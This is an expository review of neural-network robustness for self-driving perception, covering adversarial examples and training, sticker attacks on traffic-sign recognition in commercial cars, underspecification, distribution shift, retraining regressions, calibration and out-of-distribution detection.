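Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the alterations might also slightly strengthen visible features. With random targets, even a faint trace of a real deer would help to predict the label "deer", because the rest of the picture is unrelated to the label. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs after training on the random-target images, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-target images. Leakage therefore cannot explain the more striking fixed-target result. Ilyas's team replied that it had designed the fixed-target version partly to rule out leakage.

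A second objection was that some adversarial examples exploit nothing in the data. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes images altered to fool one network without changing the answers of ten similar networks. The alterations fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard alterations fooled a newly trained network 52% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these alterations, the new network learned the visible content and got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% when the experiment used standard alterations.

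Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, in which a network had to tell all-black images from all-white ones. The images had slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can still give the right answer after changes of almost half the range from black to white. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.5% of that range. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Fitting wrong labels did no harm to accuracy on new examples in the linear model of benign overfitting, but here it made the network fragile, and an ordinary test score would not measure that fragility.

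Replying to comments in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that removing bugs will not be enough as long as networks also rely on fragile regularities. They added that Nakkiran's images did not fool other networks and that a new network did not learn from them, as their account predicts.

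Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful the fragile features are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks by four methods, three of which learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches. On CIFAR-10 images that contained only robust features, the worst of the four methods kept 79% of its normal accuracy. On images that contained only fragile features, the worst kept 31%. They conclude that fragile features resemble shortcuts tied to one way of training.

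Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that both kinds of adversarial example are common. They trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting weights. They classed an alteration as exploiting a regularity in the data if it also changed the copies' answers, and as exploiting a bug if it changed only the attacked network's answer. Very small alterations often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited fragile regularities. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, the network returned to the correct answer for 86% of images designed to fool it alone, whereas 95% of standard adversarial examples kept their false class. A moving camera changes its view in similar ways, so bugs may be harder to exploit on the road, though these experiments used still images.

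A newer explanation is based on how networks store features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the same interference between overlapping features that Liu, Liu and Gore used to explain why wider language models do better. If 100 unrelated features each overlapped by 0.1 with the feature for "pedestrian", lowering each of them by 0.05 would lower the pedestrian score by 0.5, although no single feature would change much. This could explain why adversarial changes look like noise to people. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that such overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but networks can be vulnerable without it.

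The storage account and the fragile-feature account may describe the same thing at two levels. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that networks trained to resist adversarial changes drop their fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and less overlap between them. In an artificial dataset where the researchers had chosen which features were fragile, the networks dropped exactly those features.

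### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, replaces the ordinary loss with the loss after the worst allowed change:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σ max over δ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ)

For each batch of images, the software searches for a damaging change within the limit, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels unchanged. If the search takes ten gradient steps, training needs about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. In an early version on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

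Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the network gives up cues that are fragile but accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Its accuracy fell to 75.28% when a standard set of attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, the most robust model scored 78.80% on unaltered images, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model, and 62.12% under attacks limited to 4/255.

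Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture and training data. The adversarially trained ImageNet models scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same architecture. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so later methods may have improved on Bunzel's figures.

Accuracy under attack is also optimistic, because a stronger attack might find more errors, and only formal verification could rule them out. Adversarial training protects only against changes of roughly the size used in training. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well but failed once the changes were large enough to alter the features the networks relied on, at around 32/255 on CIFAR-10.

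Changing the data instead of the training method has been less successful. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a version of CIFAR-10 with mostly robust features, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way was partly robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their network was right on only 2.0% of images under attacks of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features.

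### Altered traffic signs

An attacker on a street can alter only objects, not the pixels in a car's camera, and the alteration has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. In 2018, researchers presented a method called RP2 that used stickers to make detectors miss stop signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives RP2's reported success rate as 63.5% against the detector it was designed for and 18.9% against others. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving conditions.

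In work presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced RP2 and two later methods for hiding signs, and developed each attack using two public detectors, without access to the cars' software. Not every car recognised both stop signs and 25 mph signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

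Two combinations each succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on detectors they were not designed for. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model. One used RP2, which had a modest record in academic tests but worked in all three runs on a car people can buy. The low average therefore does not show that any particular model is safe.

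One likely reason for the low success rate is that many cars keep detected signs in memory. In three of the four models, the system still had a sign in memory a minute after the researchers showed it for one second and removed it. The system cleared the sign only once the car had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work at every moment when the system could detect the sign. At 5 mph, the speed in these tests, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the other seconds, it has only about a 10% chance of hiding it for the whole approach (0.9²²).

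Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that make a car see a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough. An attack with a 10% chance of working in each second has about a 90% chance of working at least once in 22 seconds. Wang and colleagues proved that, with this kind of memory, hiding a sign is never easier than faking one. When they recalculated earlier results to account for memory, the reported success rates of some hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

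But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The cars' networks probably also differ from the public detectors the team used to prepare the attacks. Speed could matter too. At 30 mph the car would cover the same 50 metres in about 4 seconds, and the attack in the example would hide the sign about 66% of that time. The tests took place on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, so they provide little evidence about faster traffic or poor light.

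### Deliberate attack and ordinary variation

A network's sensitivity to small changes creates two risks for a vehicle, which engineers usually assess separately. Hazard analysis covers malfunctions that could injure someone, and threat analysis covers attacks. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combine the two because the same weakness can appear in both. In their threat analysis, they rate a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as high impact, medium feasibility (because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle) and high overall risk. They give the same three ratings to an unfamiliar object that the network fails to detect. These ratings are expert judgements, and the tests on commercial cars suggest that feasibility varies a lot between models.

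A defence against attacks can make ordinary errors more common. On Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on normal images and raises it by about 75.3 points on attacked ones, assuming that an ordinary network is right on 99.5% of normal images and always wrong under attack. The adversarially trained network therefore has the higher overall accuracy only if attackers have altered more than 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.3), or about 7%, of the images. The share on public roads is surely far lower. Accuracy on small photographs is a poor measure of harm, but a carmaker would still need a strong reason to accept more ordinary misses for this protection.

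Resistance to small pixel changes also doesn't cover the changes that occur naturally. When a car moves slightly, a pixel at the edge of a dark coat against a white wall can change by more than 100 brightness levels out of 255, while adversarial training on ImageNet typically allows for changes of up to 4 levels. Engstrom and colleagues agree that small pixel changes are only a very small part of what networks should withstand. Fog and blur change whole images, and they occur without an attacker. A sticker on a stop sign affects the cars that pass it, but if a network fails in low sun, every car that uses it can fail on the same evening.

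## Why models with equal test scores differ when conditions change

If a developer trains the same network twice, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the images, the two versions will usually have almost the same test score. But one may do much better than the other in fog or low sun. This is called underspecification, which means that many different trained networks score equally well on the test set but behave differently in other conditions.

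*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) first illustrates this problem with an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.25 per day if β is 0.5 per day and D is 4 days, and also if β is 0.3 and D is 20. Both settings fit the same early counts, but the standard epidemic model predicts that 15% of the population will be ill at the peak with the first and 53% with the second. A program that fits the model to early data will return one or the other depending on where its search started.

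### Fifty networks from one recipe

To look for the same problem in image classifiers, the team trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times.

They then used two stress tests, which measure behaviour that an ordinary test set does not. ImageNet-C contains artificially damaged copies of the ImageNet test photographs, here at the highest damage level. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

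| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would be about half a percentage point apart on ordinary images and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary images predicted little or nothing about its score on damaged ones. A good score on one kind of damage did not reliably go with a good score on another, so a company cannot assume that the network that does best on one stress test will do well on the others.

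Models with similar average accuracy can also make different errors. The ResNets had nearly equal accuracy on ObjectNet, but a typical pair gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ordinary ImageNet.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect when they trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. This test had only 287 images, but its small size did not easily explain the extra variation. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier could face a similar problem.

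Underspecification differs from the paving shortcut, which networks trained from any seed would tend to learn because paving was the better cue in the training data. If paving and a pedestrian's outline had predicted the labels equally well, chance could have decided which one the network relied on. That case is more hopeful because a network that uses the outline would score just as well on the test set, though developers would still need a stress test to find it.

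### How a large difference disappears in an average

Suppose cyclists at night make up 0.5% of the test images. Model A errs on 2% of them and model B on 40%. This moves the overall error by only

0.005 × (40 − 2) = 0.19 percentage points

If model A errs on 5% of the other images and model B on 4.81%, both have an overall error of 4.99%. Even if B were no better than A on the other images, engineers could easily miss the difference in overall error, because the standard error for a test set of 10,000 images is about 0.22 percentage points at this error rate.

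Counting errors on night cyclists separately would reveal the problem, because A gets 1 of the 50 wrong and B gets 20 wrong. But someone has to think of the category and label the images in it. If nobody has, engineers can alter one thing in an image, such as its brightness, and check whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

### Four ways in which conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a network was trained on and the kind it meets in use. On the road, there are four main kinds:

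- Changed inputs: fog, darkness, a new camera or a new city changes the images, but the correct answer for any given image stays the same.
- Changed frequencies: the same kinds of scene occur in different proportions. If night cyclists rise from 0.5% to 10% of the images, model A's overall error falls to 4.7% and model B's rises to 8.3%.
- New object types: electric scooters arrive in a city, but the network has no class for them. It can only assign them to a class it knows or treat them as background, unless a separate method flags them as unfamiliar.
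- Changed meanings: the same image calls for a different answer. Cars drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so an empty right-hand lane is the place to drive in one city and belongs to oncoming traffic in the other.

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Reweighting works when frequencies change, but when the inputs change, the network usually needs images from the new conditions, and new object types require new labels. When the meaning of the labels changes, the old labels are wrong, so training on more of the old data makes the network worse. Real shifts often combine several kinds, which makes test results hard to interpret.

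### Does a better test score carry over?

Despite underspecification, ordinary test scores can still help predict accuracy after a shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks, before and after various shifts. In many cases the two accuracies lay almost on a straight line when they were converted to z = Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy for 219 ImageNet models tested on newly collected photographs, and 98.4% for 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years.

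Their theoretical model shows how such a line can arise. Two classes form round clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|)). The shift multiplies μ by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. When there are many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ and so hardly affects accuracy. This leaves

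z after ≈ (α/γ) × z before

If α/γ is 0.7, the shift lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to about 87.5% and a better model's from 99% to about 94.8%. The better model stays ahead, but its error rate rises fivefold.

This is compatible with the results from the 50 ResNets. Across thousands of models that range from poor to excellent, a scatter of two points around the line barely weakens the correlation. But when a developer is choosing between finished networks with nearly equal test scores, their accuracy under changed conditions differs only by that scatter. The line also describes average accuracy, so it doesn't show how well a model performs on cyclists at night.

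Under some shifts, models' accuracies before and after the shift do not fall on a line. On tissue samples from a hospital not in the training data, models with 95% accuracy before the shift scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. When random noise of equal strength in every direction was added to CIFAR-10 images, a line accounted for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariances as the images, which fits their theory.

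Wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make models that are more accurate before a shift less accurate after it, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. The linear model of benign overfitting suggests how this can happen. If a change in conditions made its private inputs non-zero on new examples, the weights that fitted the wrong labels would start to cause errors.

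### Artificial damage and real weather

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, which are versions of ImageNet-C that apply 27 kinds of damage to three driving datasets. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that newer detectors (YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR) still lose accuracy steadily as the damage to everyday photographs increases. In tests like these, every damaged image has an undamaged original, so any drop in accuracy must come from the damage. But artificial rain leaves out other changes that come with real rain, such as people carrying umbrellas and reflections on the road.

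Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used real weather instead. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K, then tested them on ACDC, a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both misses and false alarms. The table gives the drop in each condition as a percentage of the clear-weather score, with any improvement counted as zero.

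| Detector | Clear-weather score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

Every detector did worst at night. YOLO11m, which had the best clear-weather score, missed 45% of the labelled people in clear daylight and 64% at night. These figures count misses in single images, so they overstate how many people a car that tracks them over time would miss.

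The change of dataset probably explains part of these results. Three of the five detectors did at least as well in fog as in clear weather. Fog does not improve camera images, so the ACDC fog scenes must be easier for some other reason.

Trucks were also rarer in the night set, which has only 22 in 487 images, about 14 times fewer per image than the clear-weather set. YOLO11m's precision for trucks, the share of its truck reports that were correct, fell from 67% to 13%. Yet on the published figures, its false truck reports also fell, from about 0.18 per image to 0.07. Precision fell mainly because there were so few trucks to find, although the detector also found a smaller share of them (5 of the 22).

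The comparison between detectors is weaker still, because Mahin and colleagues trained each one with a single seed. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, but another seed might have changed the order. In bad conditions, YOLO11m averaged 0.51 and Faster R-CNN 0.45, so a carmaker that chose Faster R-CNN for its smaller relative drop would have chosen the detector that performed worse in those conditions.

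### Moving to another city

The usual nuScenes training and test sets both include scenes from Boston and Singapore, so testing on them does not show whether a system works in a city it was not trained on. *CityGen* (2026) therefore proposes training on all the Singapore scenes and testing on all the Boston ones, for both detection and planning.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a camera-based planner, SparseDrive, only on data from Boston. Its planned paths were on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston, and 1.06 to 1.32 metres away in three districts of Singapore. In Boston, 0.01% of planned paths led to a collision, compared with 0.10% to 0.51% in Singapore. The Boston collision rate is too close to zero for a precise ratio between the two cities, but path error clearly rose. Because Singapore drives on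 the left, the figures reflect both unfamiliar streets and a different traffic rule, and they do not show how much of the loss came from perception.

Letting the planner adapt to the new streets without labels removed 8% to 46% of the increase in collisions, depending on the district. *RoCA* (2025) reports a smaller problem for the same planner and move to new streets, with a collision rate of 0.114% before its own adjustments and 0.096% after. Any single measurement of how well a planner transfers therefore depends heavily on how researchers train and score it.

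### How far large-scale pretraining helps

Pretraining means training a network on a large general collection of images before adapting it to a particular task. In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, the pretrained BiT lost 34 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet, compared with 50 for ResNet-50. BiT is also a larger network, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. The variation between seeds persisted, and it more than doubled on images with altered contrast.

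Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy both before and after a shift, but often only moved a model further up the same line. This happened with satellite images, but with wildlife camera photographs the pretrained models followed a different line. The team suggests that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with wildlife cameras in new positions, but not with satellites that always look straight down. If that is right, pretraining helps a car most when the pretraining data contain the kind of variation the car will meet.

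Newer foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for use in many tasks, show a similar advantage. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector with about 100 million weights, trained on top of a pretrained network whose weights stayed fixed. The detector set a record on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and led by a wider margin on COCO-O, a version with different kinds of images. This is good evidence that pretraining makes detectors more robust, but neither dataset measures how many pedestrians a car misses at night.

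### Why retraining can break what worked

Developers retrain their networks as new data comes in, and each new version can fail on images that the old one got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues call each such image a negative flip in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). Two ResNet-152 networks trained from different starting weights both had 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, but differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences are evenly split, replacing one network with the other introduces errors on about 5% of the images and corrects errors on about as many.

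An update that lowers a model's overall error rate can still introduce new errors. In one experiment, doubling the training data reduced the error rate from 28.6% to 23.7%, but 4.0% of the test images went from right to wrong (negative flips). About 8.9% must therefore have gone from wrong to right. Training minimises the average loss, which does not depend on which images the old model got right. Starting from the old model's weights did not prevent negative flips either.

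Adding classes can also make a network misclassify images it used to get right. Suppose a network gives a cyclist a score of 3.0 for "cyclist" and 2.0 for "pedestrian", so the right answer wins by a margin of 1.0. If developers add the class "scooter rider" and it scores 3.2 on the same image, the network gets the image wrong. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). After they added classes, the error rate on the original classes rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, and 9.2% of the images flipped from right to wrong. Their training method, which protects the margins of the old classes, reduced the flips to about 6%.

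*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an updated model may also be vulnerable to attacks on particular images where the old version was robust.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips, which are images that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. They penalised the new network for moving away from the old network's outputs, with six times the weight on images that the old network had classified correctly. When they retrained the same network on the same data, this cut the flips from 6.4% to 2.4% and hardly changed the error rate. When they doubled the data, flips fell only from 4.0% to 2.9% and the error rate rose from 23.7% to 24.8%, so the new network made about one more error overall for each flip it avoided. That would not be worthwhile for a photo app, but it may be for a car if the company's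 safety evidence depends on scenes that the old version handled well.

Engineers can catch some of these failures before release with regression tests. They keep a fixed set of recorded or simulated scenarios, run every new version through all of them, and investigate any that the old version passed but the new one fails. The set can include situations that have already caused problems, such as the encounters with stopped school buses that led to one of Waymo's safety recalls.

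These tests cover only the scenarios in the set. If an update breaks one scenario in 1,000 and the set contains 1,000 independent ones, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even if one does fail, the engineers may repair it without finding other kinds of failure. If they keep training until a version passes, the set also becomes less reliable, like an overused test set. Withholding some scenarios from the engineers until the final check reduces that problem, but the tests still won't cover situations that nobody has recorded or imagined.

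## How confident a network is on inputs unlike its training data

Most classifiers give a confidence score with every answer, but the score can be high even for an image unlike anything in the training data. A car that slows down only when the score is low might therefore not slow down in an unfamiliar situation. A reliable warning would help because regression tests cannot include situations that nobody has imagined.

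### What softmax confidence measures

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score z for each class. A formula called softmax then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 gives 88% confidence. Tripling both scores raises the difference to 6 and the confidence to 99.8%.

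This formula does not compare the image with the training data. Scores of 3 and 1 give the first class a confidence of 88%, and so do scores of −7 and −9, even though the second pair may mean that the image looks like neither class. The confidences must also add up to 100% across the network's classes, so a classifier for pedestrians, cyclists and cars has to divide 100% among those three even when the image shows a horse.

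### High confidence far from the training data

Many image networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that such networks become arbitrarily confident far from their training data (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, 2018).

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying every value in an image by a growing factor α eventually moves the image into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each score has the form αv + a, where v and a are constants, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α and the confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting image, provided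 no two classes have identical weights in a region. Dividing all the scores by a constant does not prevent this, because a larger α cancels out the division.

The theorem does not directly apply to real images, because they have a maximum brightness, so the team also ran experiments. To make a CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confident about random noise, they typically had to multiply the pixel values by about 8, which put the values outside the valid range. When they forced the values back into that range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

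They also trained a second network to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence as much as possible. The table gives each network's average confidence in percent.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained against noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 74.5 |
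| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 |

The extra training did not reduce accuracy. It worked well on noise and house numbers but did not help with photographs of other objects, the case that matters most on a road.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A confidence can also be misleading on familiar images. Calibration is the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated network satisfies

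P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p, so 80 out of 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of how far a network falls short is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If 600 answers have an average confidence of 95% but are right 85% of the time, and 400 have a confidence of 70% and are right 65% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

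*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.9 for a much older five-layer network. The deeper network was more accurate but overconfident.

The training loss probably explains this. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. Tripling the scores in the two-class example cuts the loss on a correct answer from 0.13 to 0.002. On a new image that the network gets wrong, the same change raises the loss from 2.1 to 6.0, but this doesn't affect training because the image isn't in the training set.

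Temperature scaling is a simple repair in which developers divide all the raw scores by one number, T, chosen to give the lowest loss on held-out images. With T = 3, the 99.8% in the example returns to 88%. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's answers do not change. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3.

A network can be well calibrated and still be useless. If one region in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, a detector that assigns every region a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish the regions with pedestrians from the rest. Calibration is also an average, so underconfidence elsewhere can offset overconfidence about cyclists at night.

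### What a shift does to calibration

Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to choose T come from the same distribution as the images in use. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the distributions differ, using images with 16 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. They also tested ensembles, which average the confidences of several networks trained from different random seeds. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the calibration error across the damaged test sets, in percentage points. A quarter of the sets had errors above the upper quartile.

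| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Ensembles benefit from the same differences between seeds that make a single network unpredictable. If three of five networks are 99% confident that an odd shape is a pedestrian and the other two are 99% confident that it is a cyclist, the average for "pedestrian" is only about 60%. But if all five have learned the same shortcut, they agree and the average stays high. Five networks gave most of the benefit in these tests, but they need about five times as much computation per frame as one network, which is a real drawback in a car.

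Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner's *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent networks, unlike older ones, are often underconfident on images like their training data. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly, but its confidence was too low, giving a calibration error of 9.4 points. Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly corrected this error. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, the recent models' calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

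This improvement occurs because the model's excess caution on familiar images happens to offset the overconfidence caused by a shift, so a carmaker should not count on it in every kind of weather. Temperature scaling can even undo the improvement by removing the caution that was offsetting the overconfidence. For EVA, a recent model, scaling increased the calibration error by 3.4 points at the highest level of image damage. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that scaling left one model's error almost unchanged, at about 40 points, on satellite images with heavy cloud.

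*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 420 models and eight tasks with mostly natural shifts, such as new hospitals and new wildlife camera sites. Ensembles of networks fine-tuned from foundation models were the best calibrated. For a single network, including a few unrelated images when fitting the correction to its confidence scores helped. However, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data, and none of the eight tasks involved driving.

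### Three ways to detect unfamiliar inputs

Calibration concerns images that belong to one of the known classes. For an object outside those classes, no answer is right, so the system needs a separate signal that the input is unfamiliar. Pavlitska and colleagues list such detection among the ways to reduce the risk from objects that a driving network has never seen. (Tesla's software for detecting a degraded camera view deals with a narrower problem.)

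Score-based methods use the network's own outputs. The simplest raises an alarm when the highest softmax confidence is below a threshold. In the experiments by Hein and colleagues, a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of house numbers and 72% of CIFAR-100 images. A variant called energy uses the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

energy = −ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

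The energy is −3.1 for scores of 3 and 1, and 6.9 for scores of −7 and −9, so this method separates two cases that have the same softmax confidence. It can still fail if an unfamiliar object produces high scores.

Density-based methods train a second model to estimate how probable an image is and reject improbable ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that these models can rate unfamiliar images as more probable than images like their training data. They trained a density model on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then measured how many bits it needed for each colour value in an image, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. It needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for images of house numbers. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits, so the model rated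 the house numbers as vastly more probable. Two other types of density model had the same fault. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more probable.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) links the problem to simplicity, because plain images got the highest densities whatever they showed. By analogy, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has only about 900. A density threshold would accept 1,000 heads in a row as the most normal sequence, although anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Fog also makes images plainer, so a density model might rate a foggy street as more normal than a clear one. Correcting the density for image complexity greatly improved detection in the 2019 tests.

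Feature-distance methods look inside the classifier. They record the values that one of its layers produces for each class in training, then measure how far a new image lies from the nearest class. The Mahalanobis distance allows for how much each feature normally varies:

distance² = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

Here φ is the list of feature values for the new image, μ is the average for the class, and Σ holds the variances and covariances. If one feature normally varies by 1 and an unrelated one by 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 100 in the second. This method can fail because the classifier learned its features to tell the known classes apart. If those features leave out whatever distinguishes a horse from a cyclist, the horse's feature values will be close to the cyclist average.

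### When detection cannot be learned

Part of the difficulty is that the training data contain only familiar examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a method, given enough data, can get close to the best possible detector without knowing in advance which unfamiliar inputs will appear. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap in any way at all, no method can do this. Even if they never overlap, a detector built from a fully connected network can do it only when the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of digital images is finite, but there are 256^150,528 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so this exception doesn't help in practice.

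Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. For example, a detector can accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. Such a detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill in the familiar region.

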